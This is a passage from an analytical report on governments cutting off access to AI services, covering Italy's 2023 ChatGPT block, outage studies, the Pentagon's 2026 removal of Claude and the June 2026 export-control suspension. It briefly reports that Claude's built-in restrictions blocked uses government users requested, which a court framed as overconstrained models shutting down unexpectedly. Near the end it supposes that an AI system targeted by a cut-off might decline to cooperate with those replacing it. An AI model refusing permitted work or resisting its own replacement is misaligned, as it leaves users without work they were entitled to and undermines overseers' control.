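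A high cost therefore doesn't rule out a cut-off. A government that believed an AI system threatened its survival might accept losses it would never accept in a dispute over a contract. It is less clear how large those losses could be. Iran gave up perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a year's output, and an economy that ran on AI could lose far more. The record also leaves out governments that considered a shutdown and decided it was too expensive.

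Most of the costliest shutdowns took place in countries where the people who lost money could not vote the government out. Democracies also shut down the internet. Access Now counts 65 shutdowns in India in 2025, though Indian officials have often cut only mobile internet, and only in one district or state.

### Silencing people is different from bargaining with them

Mubarak and the Iranian authorities wanted to stop people from communicating, and shutting down the internet did that directly, without anyone having to believe a threat or agree to a demand. Shutdowns are therefore evidence of how much harm to itself a sender will accept, but they provide little evidence of whether a target would have given in before a cutoff.

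Brazil is an exception. In 2015 and 2016, Brazilian judges blocked WhatsApp several times because the company had not given investigators data about some users. The block in May 2016 affected 100 million people for a day. It had little chance of working, since WhatsApp had no access to the encrypted messages.

West puts the cost of that day at 39 million dollars, which is about what the formula gives if WhatsApp is worth 0.23 per cent of output. That percentage comes from an American study of Google, Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia and other free services combined, so losing WhatsApp alone probably cost less. People can also often get around a block on a single service, which is much harder in a national blackout.

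Another difference is that exemptions can defeat the purpose of an AI shutdown. Iran could leave a bank or a loyal newspaper online because their connections were no use to the protesters. A government could likewise keep an AI service running for hospitals while it put pressure on the company. But if it thought the model itself was dangerous, every exempt hospital would keep that model in use.

Finally, a government can cut only the networks it controls, and Starlink terminals bypass networks on the ground by connecting to satellites. Access Now counted 14 shutdowns aimed at satellite internet in 2025, up from four in 2024. On 30 September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity. A power cut would also stop the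 banks and state offices that Iran had been careful to keep connected.

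## Italy's block on ChatGPT and later AI outages

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released it, and regained it on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, trace the dispute to a fault that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and OpenAI complied by blocking Italian internet addresses. OpenAI risked a fine of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales if it did not address the authority's concerns.

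Within four weeks, OpenAI conceded to the authority by adding age checks to keep out children under 13 and letting people object to the use of their data for training. It's hard to say how much the loss of Italian users contributed, because OpenAI also faced the fine and the risk that other European regulators would follow Italy.

The authority did not have to bear the cost of the block. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, complained that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. According to WashU's summary of the research, Jeremy Bertomeu objected that the authority had consulted neither elected officials nor the people affected. The criticism may be fair, but it is also a reason for companies to take such a regulator seriously. Like the regulator in the tax office example, the authority could order a cut-off that elected politicians might have found too expensive.

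The block gave economists a natural experiment, an unplanned event that resembles a controlled trial. Italians lost ChatGPT suddenly, for reasons unrelated to the economy, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Researchers could therefore compare the changes in each country, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if Italian programmers' output fell by 10 per cent and French programmers' output fell by 4 per cent over the same days, researchers would attribute the other 6 percentage points to the block. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the block.

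### Three studies of programmers

The first results came within three weeks of the block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that the output of users in Italy fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered.

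That figure covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can install, by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included about 960 such Italians, so around 12 fewer of them published a release on each of the two days. Given the margin of error, the fall could be anywhere from a tenth to nine tenths. Their total activity on GitHub did not change significantly.

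Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that programmers had spent those two days finding a way around the block. On the first working day, there was a jump in Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Over the week, about 9 per cent more Italians than expected used hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are.

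The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They looked at the four working days before the block and the first four after it. Overall, Italians were as likely as before to produce something on a given day, but their daily chance of closing an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) fell by almost a third, from a low level.

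Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have misled these users, citing a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to programming questions were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. They think it may also simply have distracted them.

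Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it ended. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests (requests to merge changes into a project). During the block, Italian productivity fell by 6.4 per cent. Among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

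Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the block, although the evidence for this is weaker. If the effect is real, a long cut-off would slow learning as well as current work.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first study | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Releases down by about half among users with an organisation |
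| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second study | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | No overall change in output, and more output from less experienced users |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Productivity down 6.4 per cent, and 15.2 per cent among novices |

The findings disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. A programmer can put off a release for two days and keep writing code, so releases can fall by half while total activity stays the same.

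Bonabi and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to time. Software takes weeks to design, write and test, so four days may be too short to see the damage. But their weekly estimates don't fit this explanation well, because the largest drop came in the first week, which includes the days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. Compared with the last week before the block, Italian productivity was down 8 per cent in the first week, 3 per cent in the second, 1 per cent in the third and 7 per cent in the fourth.

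The two teams also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mostly recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. This doesn't seem to explain why their findings differ, because Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they used counts. The studies also defined less experienced users differently, with one taking the newer half of accounts and the other the newest quarter. Perhaps only real beginners depended on ChatGPT by then.

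The 6.4 per cent figure may be somewhat too high. Italian productivity was already slipping relative to the other two countries in February and March, though not by a statistically significant amount. Measured against only the four weeks before the block, the fall is about 4 per cent.

Evasion lowers the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT, because the studies count Italians who kept using it through a VPN as people who had lost it. To check for this, Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, when they assumed few people had a VPN yet, and found a similar effect. But Italians' searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of the block, which weakens this check.

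The researchers disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give European launch dates of July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. The only close substitute was therefore probably GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completed lines of code. Productivity fell by 5.2 per cent in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in those it did not. Some people may have switched to Copilot, but the difference is too small to be sure.

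The longer study is the better guide to a cut-off that lasts weeks. It suggests that losing ChatGPT in 2023 reduced programmers' public work by perhaps 4 to 6 per cent on average, and beginners' work by considerably more.

### The fall in Italian share prices

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how the block affected share prices. They rated companies by how many of their workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up, and matched Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the block, the shares of highly exposed Italian companies did about 9 per cent worse than expected from this comparison. The effect was larger for small and young companies. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change, so the block's effect on Italian business overall could have been close to zero.

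Nine per cent is far more than four weeks of lost work would explain. A company worth 20 years of its profits would lose only about 0.4 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for four weeks. Investors must have been worried about something longer-lasting, unless exposed Italian companies had a bad month for other reasons. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block damaged confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. Share prices of exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits this explanation.

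A government that cuts off an AI service may therefore face economic costs after the service returns, if investors expect it to cut off access again.

The block also made it harder for people to follow the market. In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the same team used software that detects AI-written text to show that financial analysts in Italy used less AI during the block. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

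### Reliance since 2023

These results are now dated. In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was a chatbot that people consulted in a browser window. Almost everyone in Italy had done their job without it five months earlier and could go back to working that way.

By 2026 many programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counts almost 7.8 million public commits that 185,517 people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over 13 months. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, put Claude Code's share of all GitHub commits at about 4 per cent in February.

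METR also had trouble measuring what programmers would lose without AI. In 2025 it had found that experienced developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI, although they believed it sped them up. It started a new experiment to see whether this had changed, but could not finish it. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that developers had become unwilling to work without AI, even for a study. METR has since considered shorter experiments with higher pay. The people who would lose most from a cut-off are the least likely to volunteer for one, so such experiments may understate the loss.

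The amount of code AI writes is also a poor measure, by itself, of how much developers rely on it. According to the trade publication LeadDev, a study of successive generations of coding tools by the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that developers with autonomous agents wrote 741 per cent more lines of code but made only 65 per cent more pull requests. If these developers lost AI and returned exactly to their old level, they would write 88 per cent fewer lines but make only 39 per cent fewer pull requests. They might fall below their old level if they had lost practice or if nobody understood the code the agents had written.

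### What happens when a service fails

AI services also stop by accident. On 29 September 2026, errors began at 14:00 UTC across Claude's chat apps, Claude Code and the interface that other companies' software uses to access the models. Anthropic's incident report, *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026), records that engineers had dealt with the first errors by 14:36. A second fault then kept many people from signing in. Most services were working again at 14:59, although some messages from that hour may have been lost.

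ChatGPT had 22 incidents in the twelve months to early September 2026, according to Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which tracks user complaints. They lasted about an hour each on average and 22.5 hours in total, or a quarter of one per cent of the year. A worldwide failure on 25 July hit both the ChatGPT app and developers whose products depend on OpenAI's models (Pavithran, *ChatGPT down in UAE*). It lasted more than an hour, according to Slížek's *ChatGPT měl celosvětový výpadek, trval více než hodinu*.

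Incident reports show how long a service was down but not what its users lost. Most research on those losses concerns financial markets, where trades are recorded minute by minute. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examined trading during ChatGPT outages. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6 per cent during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the university where the research took place. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news, according to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret the news.

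A 6 per cent fall in trading does not mean a 6 per cent loss to the economy, because investors can trade an hour later and some of the trades may have been bad ideas. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study whether AI leads small investors to make the same trades at the same time, and concluded that this herding creates a new risk for the whole market. An outage might briefly reduce that risk. But *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that share prices take longer to reflect new information while ChatGPT is down.

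Much of the data in these recent studies is from 2023 and 2024, but newer data are starting to appear. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper on how share prices respond to news during outages of Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT.

### Four days without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer interruption. The researchers asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to give up AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary.

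The participants put some tasks off until the study was over and dropped others. They accepted lower standards, for example by sending emails in imperfect English. Some worked overtime because they had forgotten how long things took without AI. But they also understood their work better and felt that it was their own. A few got more useful help from colleagues than they usually got from a chatbot.

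One student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Unlike most Italian programmers in 2023, she had no earlier way of working to return to. But Oh and colleagues studied only ten volunteers, so they can't show how common this is, and they did not measure how much work the volunteers completed.

### From an hour to several months

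Suppose an insurance office handles 40 claims a day without AI and 100 with it, or 120 when it needs to catch up. A one-hour outage in an eight-hour day leaves it seven or eight claims behind, and it catches up the next day. If the AI stops for 20 working days, the office falls 1,200 claims behind and needs another 60 working days to clear them. Some customers will have run out of money by then. Someone who looked only at the one-hour outage would wrongly conclude that the office could do without AI with little harm.

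A long cut also gives people time to adapt. Within a month, the office could hire temporary staff or move to another company's model. The cost per day can therefore be higher or lower than in an outage. Outages provide some evidence about what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity, but very little about vulnerability, the harm that remains once people have adapted.

People who expect a service back within the hour also don't cancel contracts, lay off staff or sell shares in companies that depend on it. A deliberate cut-off has no certain end, and the fall in Italian share prices suggests that this uncertainty can cost more than the lost work. The withdrawal of two of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 is therefore a closer comparison.

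Outages are better evidence about fallbacks. *OpenAI's ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot* (Chowdhury, 2026) reported that Claude, Gemini and Grok also had disruptions when ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2026. Services can fail together because they share a supplier, or because users of the failed service crowd onto the others. Crowding could also follow a deliberate cut-off. If a government stopped one large AI company overnight, all its customers would look for a replacement at once, and the remaining companies might not have enough computing power to serve them.

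## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, 2026

The US Department of Defense took about seven months to drop its main AI supplier, Anthropic, in 2026, which gave rival companies time to take over the work. The government was the sender and Anthropic was the target. The government withheld payments and tried to stop other companies from doing business with Anthropic, but nobody cut off Anthropic's chips or electricity.

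### How the military came to rely on one model

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the security requirements for the military's classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on them, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025.

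Claude was widely used at the Pentagon by the time of the dispute, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Staff used it to search large datasets, and many wrote software with Claude Code. Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence contractor Palantir that analyses intelligence and helps armed forces choose targets. The military used Claude in its operations against Iran.

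Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and could not launch a weapon. The Pentagon could therefore do much of the same work without it, but more slowly.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations with Anthropic, said he had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about relying on one software provider without an alternative. He called this "a whoa moment for the whole leadership at the Pentagon" (Fortune, 2026).

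### What each side wanted

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to drop most of its restrictions, but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. A promise to stay within the law would not have settled the surveillance objection, because surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cites social media posts and gun permits, which the Pentagon can already collect. AI could make it much easier to use such records against civilians.

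The Pentagon objected to negotiating each use with a supplier. A senior official told Axios that it was often unclear what counted as surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that Claude might unexpectedly block something the military needed (*Axios' Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute (2026)*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to a court opinion summarised in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

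Each side therefore had some power over the other, because the Pentagon could stop paying and Anthropic could refuse uses for which the Pentagon had no other approved model. Hegseth complained of being "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", in a post quoted by Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

### The threat and the refusal

In mid-February the Pentagon threatened to end the partnership. An official told Axios that everything was on the table, but that there would have to be "an orderly replacement". By admitting this while making a threat, the official showed Anthropic that the Pentagon could not stop using Claude at once without harming itself. But the dispute was now public, which made it harder for the Pentagon to back down. One person familiar with the matter said that senior officials had welcomed the chance to pick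 a public fight.

Anthropic did not give in, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. He wrote, "We don't need it, we don't want it," in a post quoted by ExecutiveGov, but the order gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase Claude out.

On the same day, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, called the move unprecedented. Hegseth also declared that companies doing business with the military could not have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

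As in the tax office example, Anthropic seems to have believed the Pentagon's threat and still refused. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the department was entitled to choose its contractors, and promised to help with a smooth transition if it chose someone else. The company apparently cared more about the two limits than about the contract.

The ban on other business threatened to cost Anthropic much more than losing the contract itself. In court, the company presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On the Pentagon's side, contractors would bear most of the burden of such a ban, so the Pentagon could use it to increase the pressure with relatively little harm to itself. Rather than give in or accept the loss,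 Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Hegseth may also have weakened the pressure by writing that the decision was final, which gave Anthropic less reason to change its terms.

### Replacing the model is the quick part

A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. The magazine estimated that this would take minutes on a classified network. Other estimates were much longer because they included the work surrounding a model.

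Software that runs on a classified network needs security approval. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems that had run on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

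Many of the instructions and automated steps around Claude also needed rebuilding. Palantir had used Claude Code to create several of Maven's workflows, so it would have to change parts of its own software as well as replace the model. Developers elsewhere stood to lose agents they had built to sort through large amounts of data.

Retraining people is harder to quantify, and the most skilled Claude users would have the most to relearn. Users who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

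A wind-down period greatly reduces these losses. Suppose an intelligence office saves 1,000 hours of work a month with Claude. It needs six months to get another model approved, and its staff need 500 hours to rebuild workflows and retrain. The office would lose 6,500 hours if its access to Claude ended immediately, but only 500 if it could keep using Claude until the new model was ready.

But the long wind-down made the official reason for the cut-off look weaker. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon called its products a security risk while requiring it to keep supplying them for up to six months. McNamee relayed a Washington Post report in March that Claude remained a key part of the campaign in Iran and that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that stopping at once would have caused the kind of sudden failure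 it was trying to avoid, but that reply also confirms how harmful an immediate cut-off would have been.

### The deadline moves

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo that gave the department 180 days, until 2 September. A second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

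Alper reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that the March memo allowed exemptions for work that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative". Offices seeking an exemption had to submit a plan to limit the risks. Officials also had to prioritise removing Claude from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence.

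As with Rusal, exemptions and extensions let the government reduce the damage without withdrawing the measure. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a flurry of requests.

Contractors had to certify by the deadline that they had complied. This was difficult even for willing companies, because a contractor may use an application without knowing that its maker relies on Claude. Turner also pointed out that code from Anthropic might be hidden in open-source software.

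Orders moved slowly through the military as well. The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May, although it was less than a page long. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find all their uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September, to leave time before the Pentagon's deadline.

Some people delayed on purpose. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they thought Claude was better than its rivals and the order was wasteful. Some Pentagon staff were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Some contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

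A sender's own staff may doubt that it will carry out a threat, and their doubts can make the threat harder to carry out. If enough offices wait for a settlement, the military will still depend on Claude when the deadline arrives, which makes a settlement more attractive.

The government gave them some reason to wait. In early September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, noted that the administration was not entirely united on Anthropic. (The Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which concerned two of Anthropic's most capable models, was a separate measure.)

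### When the Pentagon stopped using Claude

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

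In October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations. Belfiore (2026) noted in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that Sankar was speaking for a military contractor whose platform had included Claude.

Neither man is a neutral witness. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and Palantir's contracts related to Maven could be worth more than a billion dollars. But their accounts agree that the military moved most or all of its classified work within about eight months. That was faster than the 12 to 18 months Saunders had mentioned. One likely reason is that Saunders was describing the certification of a whole new system, while Maven could keep much of its existing software.

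The harm to the military is harder to measure. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. One contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said, Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The models had changed in the meantime, so the contractor and Michael could both have been right.

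An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, which could not connect to the official's inbox or let the official build agents. Putting Claude on the platform would not have added those features, so the twelvefold difference does not measure the loss from removing Claude.

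### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so two courts ruled on the dispute. In the spring, a California judge temporarily blocked the wider government ban, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) that the appeals judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, and they weighed that concern against what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In their order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), they also called the legal questions "novel and difficult".

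The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September the appeals court ruled against the company by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |
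| Was it a supply-chain risk? | No, the law concerns dangers such as sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms | Yes, the Pentagon had ample support for its conclusion |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, an order she called a "secondary boycott". The government had already retreated from that order. Its lawyers told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according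 to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The appeals court was more concerned about the risks in combat. The majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

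The courts also seem to describe Claude differently. Lin found that once the Pentagon had the model, Anthropic could not technically enforce its two contract limits or directly see how the Pentagon used it. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Both descriptions can be true, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a classified network, even if Anthropic has no way to switch it off there.

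Because the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. The military and its contractors may not use Claude in defence work that the 2018 law covers, but contractors may use it for other customers. The president's ban no longer binds civilian agencies.

Neither ruling forces the Pentagon to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. A government can therefore end its own purchases fairly easily. Lin's ruling makes it harder to also threaten an American company with the loss of its other customers, which would have cost Anthropic far more.

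On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the three-judge panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon work. Winning the case would remove the security risk label, but the Pentagon might still not return as a customer.

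### What the Pentagon achieved

The threat did not get the Pentagon the contract terms it wanted from Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, the company has kept both limits. By Schelling's standard, the threat failed as soon as the Pentagon had to carry it out. Anthropic says the ban cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before it sold shares to the public.

The Pentagon was able to end its reliance on Claude because other companies sold similar models. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. A military that uses AI heavily can still threaten any one supplier, as long as another can take over the work. The Pentagon still needed time to switch, because no other model was ready on its classified networks when the dispute began.

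Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of any dispute with the supplier. It now uses several, which should make its next threat to drop a supplier less disruptive to carry out. Suppose it has 900 workflows. Replacing a company whose model runs all of them means rebuilding all 900. If three companies each run a third, replacing one means rebuilding 300, and some staff will already know how to use the other two models.

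Having several suppliers is less useful if they all object to the same things, because a customer that replaces a company for refusing a particular use may find that the next one has similar doubts. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility. But after criticism from the public and its own employees, it hurriedly added limits on surveillance like the ones Anthropic had wanted. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity.

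The Pentagon also benefited from Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic fought the designation in court but offered to help with the transition. A company trying to do the most damage might have tried to withdraw its support during the war with Iran, when the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Anthropic had other customers and a reputation to protect, and courts could hold it to its obligations. An AI system that was itself the target of a cut-off might have none of these reasons to cooperate, and if replacing it took six months, whoever imposed the cut-off would depend on it throughout that time.

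## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two newer Claude models immediately, and users worldwide lost them the same evening. The government was again the sender and Anthropic the target, but this time the government used export law to stop Anthropic from serving other customers, rather than withdrawing its own business.

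### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. The Trump administration had tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report that 9to5Mac relayed.

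On Friday 12 June, at 5.21 pm in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and told customers that the company's other models would keep running.

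Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend to argue against the order. On 23 June a customer sued the government. Three days later Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these organisations included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners.

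### Why Americans lost the models too

The order restricted foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company had to switch off the models for Americans as well to be sure of complying.

A Canadian who works in Chicago may have an American address, phone number and bank card, so ordinary account details don't reliably show a user's nationality. Establishing nationality is even harder when a company builds the model into its own software, because Anthropic receives requests from that company's systems and may know nothing about the person who typed them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised affected companies to check sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents for hidden connections to the models.

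Anthropic had little reason to prepare for the June order, which treated remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely did not count as an export if the user received no technology or source code.

The self-inflicted cost depends on whether an order removes only foreign users or everyone. Suppose a model has a million users, 400,000 of them American, and each gains 50 dollars a month from it compared with the next best model. Removing only the foreign users would cost the Americans nothing, but removing everyone would cost them 20 million dollars a month. The cost to Americans therefore depended on what Anthropic knew about its users, which officials may not have considered when they wrote the letter.

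Even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's passport, it could not have kept Fable 5 available to everyone at American companies. Legion, the customer that sued, is based in the United States and makes software for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians who work in Canada.

The letter of 26 June was easier to apply because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to the organisations on the list without asking where each employee was born. A list like this works for a hundred organisations, but not for a product like Fable 5 that anyone can sign up for. (Engineers can build narrower controls in advance, but Anthropic had none ready.)

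### What the cut-off cost

No one has published a measurement of the total loss. Legion told the court that it had instantly lost its main development tool and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). But a company that asks a court for an urgent order has to argue irreparable harm, so its claim is weak evidence of how much Legion lost.

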